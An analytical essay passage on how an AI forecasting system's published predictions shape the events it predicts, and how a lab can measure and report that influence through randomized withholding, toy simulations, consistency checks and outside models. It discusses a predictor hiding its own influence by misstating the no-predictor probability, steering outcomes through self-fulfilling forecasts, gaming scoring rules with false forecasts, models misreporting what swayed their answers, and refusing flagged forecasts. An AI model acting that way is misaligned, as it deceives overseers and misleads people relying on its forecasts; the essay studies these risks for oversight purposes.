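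A climate model can calculate the effect of a ton of carbon dioxide regardless of who emits it. But even a perfect model could not determine whether another company would have sold the oil if Saudi Aramco hadn't, because that depends on markets and governments. For a lab's predictor, a large part of the question is whether something else would have taken its place, so there is no counterpart to the emissions calculation, the most reliable part of climate attribution.

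### Measuring influence by experiment

An experiment avoids the need to model an absent world by creating that world on a small scale. Researchers have done this for digital platforms, using the measure of performative power described earlier. Written out, the definition is

P = max over actions f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all users u.

Here z(u) is a user's behavior now, z_f(u) is what it would be if the company took action f, and E is the expected value. Because P is the largest effect that any available action would have, it is at least as large as the measured effect of any one action. An investigator doesn't have to know the company's aims or how its market works.

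Hardt and colleagues applied this to an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per showing, a 21 percent rise over the second position's rate of 0.023. The search company's power is therefore at least 0.0048 on this scale.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera* (2024), ran an experiment on Google and Bing without needing access to either company's systems. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or changed it, for example by swapping the first result with the second or third, or by hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. If a participant repeated a search, the extension used the same arrangement again. The researchers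 discarded each participant's first four days of data, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study.

Over five months they recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. The largest effect was on searches that normally displayed a shopping box, where the top result lost 66 percent of its clicks when it moved down one place and advertisements and boxes also appeared.

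These estimates are convincing because the arrangement people saw was chosen at random. But they depend on the arrangement of one search not affecting what people do in the next. If bad results had made participants trust Google less, their behavior in the unaltered searches would have changed too. The researchers kept their changes small partly for this reason. An earlier Bing experiment, part of the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

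The experiment also compared one version of Google with another. It measured how much the order of results matters but could not measure how people would find websites if Google had never existed.

### Withholding answers at random

A lab could run a similar trial on its predictor. The predictor would compute and store its answer to each question, and a random number would determine whether anyone saw it. The lab could then compare how often the events happen when people have read the forecast with how often they happen when people haven't. The counterfactual oracle described earlier also hides answers at random, but for training.

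Such a trial would also let the lab score p0 directly, at least where p0 assumes silence on a single question. When the predictor withholds an answer, the world without that answer is the real one, so the lab can compare the stored p0 with what happened, as it would for an ordinary forecast. Because the lab withholds answers at random, the withheld questions should be no easier or harder than the others.

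The number of questions required depends on the size of the effect. With the usual standards, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)².

| Frequency with the answer | Frequency without it | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 117 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
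| 60% | 54% | 1,065 |

With about 60 trials per group, the earlier figure for the first row, an 18-point difference would be just large enough to stand out from chance, so the experiment would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Even with 117 questions per group, the estimate would be rough. If the lab measured an 18-point effect, the 95 percent interval would run from about 5 to 31 points.

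In the running example, 18 points is the gap between a lab with a predictor and one that never built it. Withholding the answer to one question removed only 6 points, because the predictor still answered everything else. If withholding answers has a similarly small effect for everyday questions, the lab would need more than 2,000 of them, as in the last row. A trial with 117 questions per group makes sense for events that the forecast affects more strongly, such as whether a team will start a certain experiment this week.

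The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same project, and outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 117 to about 330.

A lab could measure the effect of the predictor answering no questions at all by switching it off for randomly chosen teams or months. This would come closer to measuring the 10-point effect of consultation in the running example. But each team would count as roughly one observation, no matter how many questions it asked, and few labs have hundreds of teams.

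Staff could unintentionally spoil the trial. If they don't know that forecasts are withheld at random, they may take silence as a sign that the forecast was alarming. They may also put the same question to another company's model. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that two companies with interchangeable services can each have no performative power, because customers can always go to the other one. Likewise, a trial would find almost no effect if everyone had a substitute at hand. That result would be correct if the lab wants to know what its own predictor adds, but misleading if it wants to know what forecasts do. The lab should also exclude questions where withholding an answer could be dangerous, such as whether intruders are likely to steal a model.

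The average effect could also be close to zero because some forecasts raise the chance of an event and others lower it. To keep these effects from cancelling out, the lab can sort the questions beforehand by the gap that the world model predicts. If the model predicts an average gap of +15 points in one group and −15 in another, the trial should find similar gaps. This would be the most direct possible test of the comparison, because it would compare predicted gaps with measured ones.

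But a trial on everyday questions would test only the effect of consulting the predictor. No trial can measure how the predictor's existence has affected AI history, because there is only one history and the lab can't randomize it. Comparing labs that have predictors with labs that don't would be a poor substitute, because there are few leading labs and the richer ones are more likely to build predictors. Labs also react to each other, which breaks the assumption that made the search experiment work. In the running example, 8 of the 18 points come from investors and rivals responding to the predictor's existence, and a successful trial on everyday questions would be only weak evidence that the world model had estimated those 8 points correctly.

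### Toy worlds with a known answer

Researchers can build a small artificial world to get the right answer when the real world can't supply it. They could hold back some of the toy training cases that Bengio and colleagues suggest and use them for testing.

Their paper contains an example that would suit this purpose, although they use it to explain something else. A counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the predictor announces a probability that the counter will move right. If the announced probability is between 25 and 75 percent, the counter moves right with that probability, so any announcement in that range is correct.

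To turn this into a test of the comparison, a researcher would have to add a rule for what happens when the predictor makes no announcement, such as tossing a fair coin. If the predictor always announces 70 percent, p1 for a step to the right is 0.70 and p0 is 0.50. The influence accumulates, so after ten turns the probability that the counter is to the right of zero is 85 percent with the announcements and 38 percent without them. A world model that accounts for its own influence should get both probabilities right and report a gap of 47 points.

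Harder toy worlds could include the features that make p0 difficult to estimate, such as several labs, an investment boom that makes predictors more common, and rivals that sometimes build a replacement. Running the simulation 10,000 times each with and without the predictor would give the true p1 and p0 to within about a percentage point. If a world model treated the predictor's absence as evidence of a slump, its estimates of the gap between p1 and p0 would then be visibly larger than the true gap.

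A good score would show that the model can do the calculation when it knows how the simulated labs behave. It would be much weaker evidence about real labs, because whoever writes the simulation has to invent rules for how investors and rivals behave, and nobody knows the real ones. A bad score would be more informative, because there is little reason to trust a model's estimate for 2028 if it can't estimate its influence in a world with six simple rules.

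### Checking that the forecasts agree with one another

A lab can find some errors without knowing any outcomes, by asking the world model several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent.

One check is to have a fair coin decide whether the managers see the model's forecast. Suppose the forecast for the 2028 event is 60 percent if they see it and 54 percent if they don't. Once the lab tells the model about the coin, its forecast should be 57 percent, halfway between the two. If it is 63 percent, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

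A second check is to estimate each step of the influence separately. Suppose the model estimates that releasing the answer raises the probability of buying the extra computers from 30 to 80 percent, and that buying them raises the probability of automated research by 12 points. If the answer affects automated research only through the purchase, releasing it should add 6 points, because it makes the purchase 50 points more likely and half of 12 is 6. A direct estimate of 15 points would mean either that the model's estimates are inconsistent or that the direct estimate includes some other effect of the answer, and the lab could ask the model which.

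The lab can also check that the predictor's answers about the past don't depend on which forecast the lab supposes it has released. Bengio and colleagues require this of their predictor. For example, a question about last year's investment should get the same answer whichever number is supposed.

Language models do not reliably pass such checks. Andrews and Sarkar found that models gave incoherent stock forecasts, and the models Li and colleagues tested only partly followed an instruction to set facts aside. Even a model that does well on counterfactual questions may not estimate p0 well for a predictor that already exists, because that estimate depends on inferring hidden causes, which many tests do not require.

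Consistency is necessary for good answers but doesn't guarantee them. A model that wrongly estimated its influence as zero would always give the same number for p1 and p0, yet it would pass the coin test and the test of separate steps.

### Asking a model what influenced it

A simpler idea would be to ask the predictor how much a forecast depends on its own influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) offers discouraging evidence on a related ability, which is whether language models can tell when information in a prompt has changed their answer.

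They gave models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models to end by stating what they had relied on. They then asked each question four times without the suggestion. When a model had first given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as making no difference if it did so at least three times.

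Nine of the eleven leading models they tested acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The other two did so more often but also credited suggestions that had no influence. GPT-5.5, for example, named the suggestion in 55 percent of the cases where it mattered and in 23 percent of those where it didn't. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case gave scores from 0.50 to 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50.

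Zhou and colleagues greatly improved the scores of four smaller open models, to between 0.85 and 0.90, by fine-tuning them on examples in which the final statement matched what the repeats had shown. Training one model to state the influence in its written reasoning worked less well. It scored 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final statement that a user would read. The training also had to cover several kinds of information, because models trained only on users' suggestions became worse at recognizing the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

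This research is only indirect evidence, because it concerns how information affects a model's answer, while p1 and p0 concern how the model's answer affects the world. It still supports asking two separate questions rather than asking for a single self-assessment, because Zhou and colleagues measured the suggestion's actual effect by running the model with and without it. It also suggests that a predictor might learn to judge its influence better from correct examples. Zhou and colleagues could produce such examples easily by repeating a question, but a lab would have to get them from toy worlds or from months of withholding answers at random, and neither would cover how investors and rivals would react.

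### When the suspected cause is the judge

So far, every estimate of the gap between p0 and p1 comes from the predictor whose influence is in question. The predictor could hide that influence by raising p0 until it was close to p1. Outcomes could expose a false p1 but not a false p0, because the world without the predictor is never observed.

Bengio and colleagues would reply that their predictor has no incentive to hide anything, because no training signal rewards it for the effects of its answers. They state this more exactly as a symmetry. If we relabel future outcomes without changing the past or any of the initial probabilities, such as by swapping heads and tails for a coin nobody has tossed yet, training should treat the relabeled predictor exactly as it treats the original. A training process that favored predictors for bringing about heads would fail this condition.

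In the example of the counter that moves left and right, a predictor could steer the counter toward +5 by announcing high probabilities of moving right whenever it was below 5 and low ones when it was above. Swapping left and right turns this into a predictor that steers toward −5. A predictor that itself satisfies the symmetry has to pull equally toward both, so it can't steer steadily toward either. Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry doesn't prevent steering toward zero, which looks the same after the swap. Also, even if the training obeys the symmetry, a predictor it produces may not.

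For that reason they add a second argument, about how rare dangerous predictors are. They show that the probability of ending up with one is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot's safety check has to fail on 100 occasions for each of 100 users. If one failure in the harmful direction has a probability of 1 percent and all the failures are independent, the probability of the whole pattern is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are only an illustration.

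This argument offers much less protection against a wrong p0. One mistake is enough to misjudge the gap for one AI forecast, and at the same rate that would happen one time in a hundred. Hiding the predictor's influence on 50 forecasts would take 50 mistakes, but they need not be independent. A predictor that underestimated how strongly investors react to forecasts would get all 50 wrong in the same direction, without intending to deceive. Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power.

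The reply also depends on several assumptions that outsiders would find hard to check. The initial probabilities and the training data must not favor a particular outcome, and training must not happen to concentrate on dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry is difficult to test from a predictor's behavior alone. They suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. The search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim. Even if the design works as intended and the predictor has no incentive to misstate p0, its estimate can still be wrong.

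### Second opinions

One precaution is to put both questions to a model that another organization has trained, since that model would not be estimating its own influence. The lab would have to give it inside information, such as how often the managers consult the predictor and which budgets depend on the answers. The outside model should produce its estimate before it is given the predictor's, and ideally its training data should not include the predictor's published forecasts. Otherwise it may repeat the predictor's answers.

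If the predictor puts p0 at 57 percent and three outside models put it near 42 percent, somebody should find out why. The predictor may have information about the lab that the other models lack, or it may be underestimating its own importance. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may share the same mistake. Most language models are trained on much of the same text, including news stories about which lab reacted to which. If those stories exaggerate how fast rivals respond, all the models probably will too.

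The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each of k models has an error of size s and any two errors have a correlation of r, the error of their average is

s × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k].

If five models each have an error of 0.10 and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has an error of 0.045. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error of the average is 0.082, and even an unlimited number of models couldn't bring it below 0.077. Consulting more than four models therefore adds very little in that case.

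A lab can use toy worlds and a trial with random withholding to estimate how correlated the models' errors are, by checking whether they misjudge the same questions in the same direction. It should then look for opinions likely to be wrong in different ways. Human forecasters who know the AI industry, a simple calculation from past cases, and a model trained on different data would each be more useful than another model from the same family. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers only a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact. Predictors that read and respond to one another's forecasts could not replace separate opinions.

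## What should happen to a forecast that is flagged?

Suppose the lab has settled on 60 percent for p1 and 42 percent for p0, and the 18-point gap exceeds its threshold. The 60 percent may still be correct, but the lab has to decide what to tell people. It could publish both answers, only p0, only an answer that stays true once people have read it, a range, or nothing.

| What the lab releases | What a planner at the lab could do | What a regulator could do |
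|---|---|---|
| Both answers (60 and 42 percent) | Budget for 60 percent, without citing it as independent evidence for the budget | Judge how much rules on predictors might affect automation |
| Only p0 (42 percent) | See how far outside factors would carry automation, but not plan around the figure | Study a world without this predictor, but not prepare for the real one |
| Only an answer that stays true (60 percent) | Plan around it directly | Prepare for automation, without knowing how much the predictor contributes |
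| A range (54 to 60 percent) | Check that the plan works at both ends | See how much this one answer matters, but not the predictor's existence |
| Nothing | Fall back on a guess | Demand the figures in private, or ask another forecaster |

Publishing both answers is usually best, because it gives readers a figure to plan around and an estimate of the predictor's total influence. The other options are simpler, but each leaves out something readers need.

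### The without-predictor answer alone

Publishing only the 42 percent, which excludes the predictor's influence, would mislead readers because Heitzig's objection applies here too. Once somebody reads the answer, it describes the wrong world. If readers treat 42 percent as an ordinary forecast, the probability becomes 55.5 percent by the earlier formula, 0.45 + 0.25q. A planner who relied on the published figure would order too few computers, and a legislator would overestimate the time available.

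Readers can still compare the 42 percent with p1 to measure the predictor's influence, much as a patient who takes a drug can learn from an estimate of the risk without it. Sometimes readers can even choose the world that p0 describes. If p0 assumes that the predictor stops answering questions today, the managers could make that happen.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, defend counterfactual forecasts partly because people with different goals can use them. In their example, some officials want to give job training to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment, while others think this wastes places on people who won't benefit. A forecast of who will stay unemployed can't settle the dispute, but forecasts of how each person would fare with and without training might. In Swiss data, training tended to help high-risk workers more, so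 both groups of officials could have had what they wanted. Similarly, a manager who hopes for fast automation and a regulator who fears it could both use the pair of forecasts, 60 and 42 percent.

### An answer that stays true once people read it

The with-predictor answer avoids the false premise by allowing for its own release. It meets Bengio and colleagues' consistency condition,

q = Q(y | do(release q)),

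where y is the event, so the managers can act on the 60 percent without making it false.

But a self-consistent answer may reveal very little about the world before its release. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000, asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, whatever the original amount. If the donor instead pays £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

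The post says that few people behave like this, but that large reactions are plausible when a forecast suggests a new course of action. In its example, the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, which makes the forecast true. Anyone who saw only the zero would think the company would have failed anyway. If the AI had also given a p0 of about $100,000, the owner would have had a reason to keep it open.

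A self-consistent answer can also produce worse results than an inaccurate one. Zezulka and Genin discuss a hospital that admits pneumonia patients according to their predicted risk of death. If the predicted risk for patients with asthma is high, doctors treat them intensively and most survive. If it is low, doctors send them home and more die. Only a moderate prediction comes true, because it leads to moderate care. A lab's forecast that intruders will steal one of its models could have the same defect if the self-consistent figure prompts only moderate precautions.

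When several numbers satisfy the condition in Bengio and colleagues' design, separate software called the scaffold chooses among them, rather than the predictor. The scaffold applies audited criteria, such as preferring the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the earlier example, where 30 and 70 percent were both self-consistent, whoever writes the criteria effectively decides whether the lab spends heavily. A designer who counted faster automation as a harm would have the scaffold release 30 percent, and one who wanted to attract investment might prefer 70.

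Leaving the choice to the training process doesn't avoid this problem. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyzes training methods that ignore a prediction's effect on the outcome when they update the predictor. These methods still lead to self-consistent answers, and the post warns that a system might change outcomes in harmful ways to reach one.

When no number is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the one that comes closest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which this would lead to avoidable deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. The closest prediction is exactly 70 percent, which leads the unit to withhold extra care and misses the actual risk by 20 points.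 A prediction of 71 percent would miss by 51 points but save most of these patients. Hudson uses the example to criticize predictors that maximize their accuracy, but a scaffold that released the closest number would also choose 70 percent.

Choosing 71 percent for its good effects also has a drawback, because readers may notice and stop trusting the lab's forecasts. Zezulka and Genin imagine a similar case in Graz, where caseworkers reserve training places for people at moderate risk of unemployment. Analysts who want to narrow the gap in job prospects between men and women label more women there as moderate risks. The caseworkers suspect that the new estimates are too low and start reserving places for people labeled low-risk, who are more often men.

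It is usually better for the lab to publish both forecasts with their conditions and let readers choose between them. The lab would forecast 70 percent if the managers spend heavily and 30 percent if they don't. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes temperature forecasts this way, one for each pollution scenario. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that a correct set of conditional forecasts exists if the forecasts affect the event only through the response named in the condition, and if nothing else influences both that response and the event. If rivals and legislators also react, the lab has to include their responses in the conditions, and three yes-or-no responses require eight forecasts.

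A predictor's conditional forecasts can also influence which condition comes about. In an example that Hudson cites, two actions have a 50 and a 25 percent chance of success, and a decision-maker picks the one with the higher forecast. Under a standard scoring rule, a predictor that falsely gives the better action a 20 percent chance can expect a higher score than an honest one, because the decision-maker then picks the other action, whose result is easier to predict. Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against one another, so that each gains only by being more accurate than the others and an easier question gives none of them an advantage. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove this incentive by never rewarding the effects of a released answer, but other predictors may have it.

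### A range from silence to self-consistency

Heitzig wants the system to report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that it can't choose among self-consistent answers. The rule starts with the probability of the event if the system refuses to answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if readers acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this step until the set stops growing.

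Suppose the managers ask whether a new method of automating experiments will be standard at leading labs by 2028. If the predictor gives no answer, the probability is 0.2. If it announces p, labs invest accordingly and the probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.2 makes the probability 0.3, announcing 0.3 makes it 0.35, and announcing 0.35 makes it 0.375. Repeating this correction brings the forecast closer to 0.4, where the announced and resulting probabilities are equal. Heitzig's system would report the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. If readers adopted any number or narrower range within that interval, the resulting probability would still lie inside it.

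This simple result assumes monotonicity, meaning that announcing a higher number never makes the event less likely. It also assumes that the reaction changes without sudden jumps, and that announcing a range doesn't cause a reaction that none of the individual numbers in it would cause.

AI forecasts will often violate monotonicity, because a high forecast can prompt legal limits that make the outcome less likely. Suppose that refusing to answer leaves the probability at 0.7 and announcing p makes it 0.7 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.7 makes the probability 0.35, announcing 0.35 makes it 0.525, and further corrections swing back and forth around 0.47. Heitzig's rule still produces an interval, from 0.35 to 0.7, but its lower end would no longer stay true once announced.

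The interval also depends heavily on how strongly readers react. If announcing p makes the probability 0.2 + bp, where b is the strength of the reaction, the self-consistent answer is 0.2/(1 − b). It is 0.33 when b is 0.4, 0.5 when b is 0.6, and 1 when b is 0.8. A modest error in estimating b can therefore move the upper end a long way. People react only to the answer the system releases, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate their reactions to the answers it never gives.

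When there are several self-consistent answers, the smallest set may leave some out. In a version of Heitzig's startup example, announcing a 10, 80 or 90 percent chance of success would make that figure true, and refusing to answer would leave the chance at 40 percent. Repeated corrections lead from 40 down to 10, so the set doesn't include 80 or 90. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline wouldn't reach those answers either. But a founder would surely want to know that 90 percent was possible. Heitzig also describes a wider set, from 10 to 90 percent, that includes every self-consistent answer. The system's designers have to decide in advance which set to use, so the rule moves the choice from the system to them.

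The lower end of the interval describes a world where the predictor exists but stays silent. For the 2028 question, the interval of 54 to 60 percent therefore covers only 6 of the 18 points between the worlds with and without the predictor. The interval is also unrelated to a range over several absent worlds, which reflects doubt about what "absent" means. Once a planner has read the answer, the silent world is no longer possible. In the example of the new method, adopting any figure from 0.2 to 0.4 leads to a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and the planner should use this narrower range.

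### Refusing to answer

The predictor should not withhold every flagged forecast, even though refusal looks cautious and the Scientist AI's guardrail already withholds answers that would add too much to the probability of a specified harm. If the predictor withholds the 2028 answer, the managers fall back on their guess of 36 percent, when the true probability is 54 percent. The refusal reduces the predictor's influence by only 6 points and leaves the managers with an error of 18 points, whereas a forecast of 60 percent would have been correct.

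A refusal can also reveal what it was meant to hide. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes the economic theory of disclosure. For example, if buyers know that sellers have private test results and could publish them for free, they interpret silence as bad news. The seller with the best results therefore publishes them. Buyers then think worse of the sellers who remain silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the seller with the worst results has nothing to gain by publishing. Silence can protect a secret if publishing is costly or the seller might not have any results. A predictor can give a probability for almost any question, so readers are unlikely to believe that it had no answer.

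If a lab refuses to release flagged forecasts and releases all others, readers can infer from each refusal that the gap exceeds the threshold. The lab could hide this by also refusing to release some unflagged forecasts at random. Suppose it flags 10 percent of its AI forecasts, and withholds all of these and a tenth of the rest. A withheld forecast then has a 53 percent chance of being flagged. But nearly half of the withheld forecasts would be unflagged ones that the lab could otherwise have released.

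*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where a forecaster sometimes learns that a colleague agrees but never learns that a colleague disagrees. If the forecaster never hears about agreement either, silence gives no information about the colleague's view. The more reliably the forecaster hears about agreement, the more strongly silence suggests disagreement. By the paper's formula, if the colleague is right 80 percent of the time and the forecaster always hears about agreement, silence cuts the odds that the forecaster is right to a quarter of their previous value.

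These results also weaken the case for treating refusal as a neutral baseline. Heitzig describes it as a baseline with no information, but readers who know the rule for refusing will learn something from it. If they conclude that the hidden forecast must be dramatic, the refusal could affect them more than seeing the forecast would have.

A lab can also influence people by refusing to give a forecast. In *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an auditor decides which findings to reveal to a manager. By withholding some, the auditor changes what the manager infers from silence and can obtain a more favorable report. A lab that could refuse whenever it liked might influence investors or legislators in the same way, so any rule for refusing should be public and fixed in advance.

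Refusing to give a forecast is sometimes more dangerous than giving it. Bengio and colleagues note that their guardrail needs a separate analysis when withholding an answer isn't a safe default, as will often be the case in safety policy. Suppose the probability of automated research by 2028 is 54 percent, and a government will train inspectors for it only if it believes the probability is above 50 percent. If the predictor gives no forecast and the government adopts the managers' guess of 36 percent, it will train no inspectors.

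Refusing to release flagged forecasts would also withhold forecasts on many of the most important questions about AI. People change their plans in response to forecasts of major capabilities, laws and security failures, which is one reason those forecasts have wide gaps. Forecasts that nobody acts on are less likely to be flagged. Many near-term forecasts would be withheld, because in the earlier calculation a faster pace of research changed a two-year forecast by far more percentage points than a five-year one.

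A lab should therefore refuse only when the answer would itself help someone do harm or the question is too unclear to have a useful answer. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail with a range of harm estimates could release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. A lab could similarly send flagged forecasts to a reviewer, who would check the noise and the choice of baseline before publishing both figures.

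### The effects of publishing the gap

The statement "Our predictor raises the chance of automated research from 42 to 60 percent" is itself a prediction about AI, and people may act on it. Investors may treat the 18 points as an advertisement and give the lab more money. Rivals may decide they need a predictor too, and regulators may require a license to run one. These reactions can change p1 but not p0, because in a world where nobody built the predictor there is no gap to publish.

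Suppose that publishing a gap of g raises the probability by 0.2g, mostly by attracting investment. The self-consistent answer then has to satisfy

p1 = 0.45 + 0.25p1 + 0.2(p1 − 0.42).

The solution is about 66.5 percent, so publishing the gap widens it from 18 points to 24.5. If regulators react more strongly than investors, and publication lowers the probability by 0.2g instead, p1 falls to about 56 percent and the gap narrows to 14 points.

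In the second case, the lab may be unable to reach a consistent verdict. Suppose its threshold is 15 points and it publishes the gap only for forecasts that it flags. The unpublished gap is 18 points, so the lab flags the forecast and publishes the gap. Regulators respond, the gap falls to 14 points, and the forecast no longer qualifies for a flag. If the lab therefore keeps the gap secret, the gap returns to 18 points. The lab can avoid this problem by publishing the gap for every AI forecast, flagged or not. It could also apply the threshold to the gap as it would be without publication, and state that it does so.

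A lab can try to estimate these effects before it publishes anything. LawZero expects people to ask its predictor about the consequences of releasing the predictor's own forecasts. The lab could ask for p1 twice, once supposing that it releases only the forecast and once supposing that it also releases the gap. If the two estimates differ by no more than the noise, it can publish the gap without worrying much about the effect. If they differ widely, it could give the gap to its managers and a regulator in confidence and publish it later. The drawback is that, until then, investors would see only the 60 percent and couldn't tell how much of it depended on their own expected reaction.

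The lab also has an interest in the gap's size, because a wide gap helps it raise money and a narrow one helps it avoid regulation. If the lab could decide case by case whether to publish, it might publish wide gaps before a funding round and withhold them before a parliamentary hearing. A regulator could prevent this by setting the publication dates in advance.
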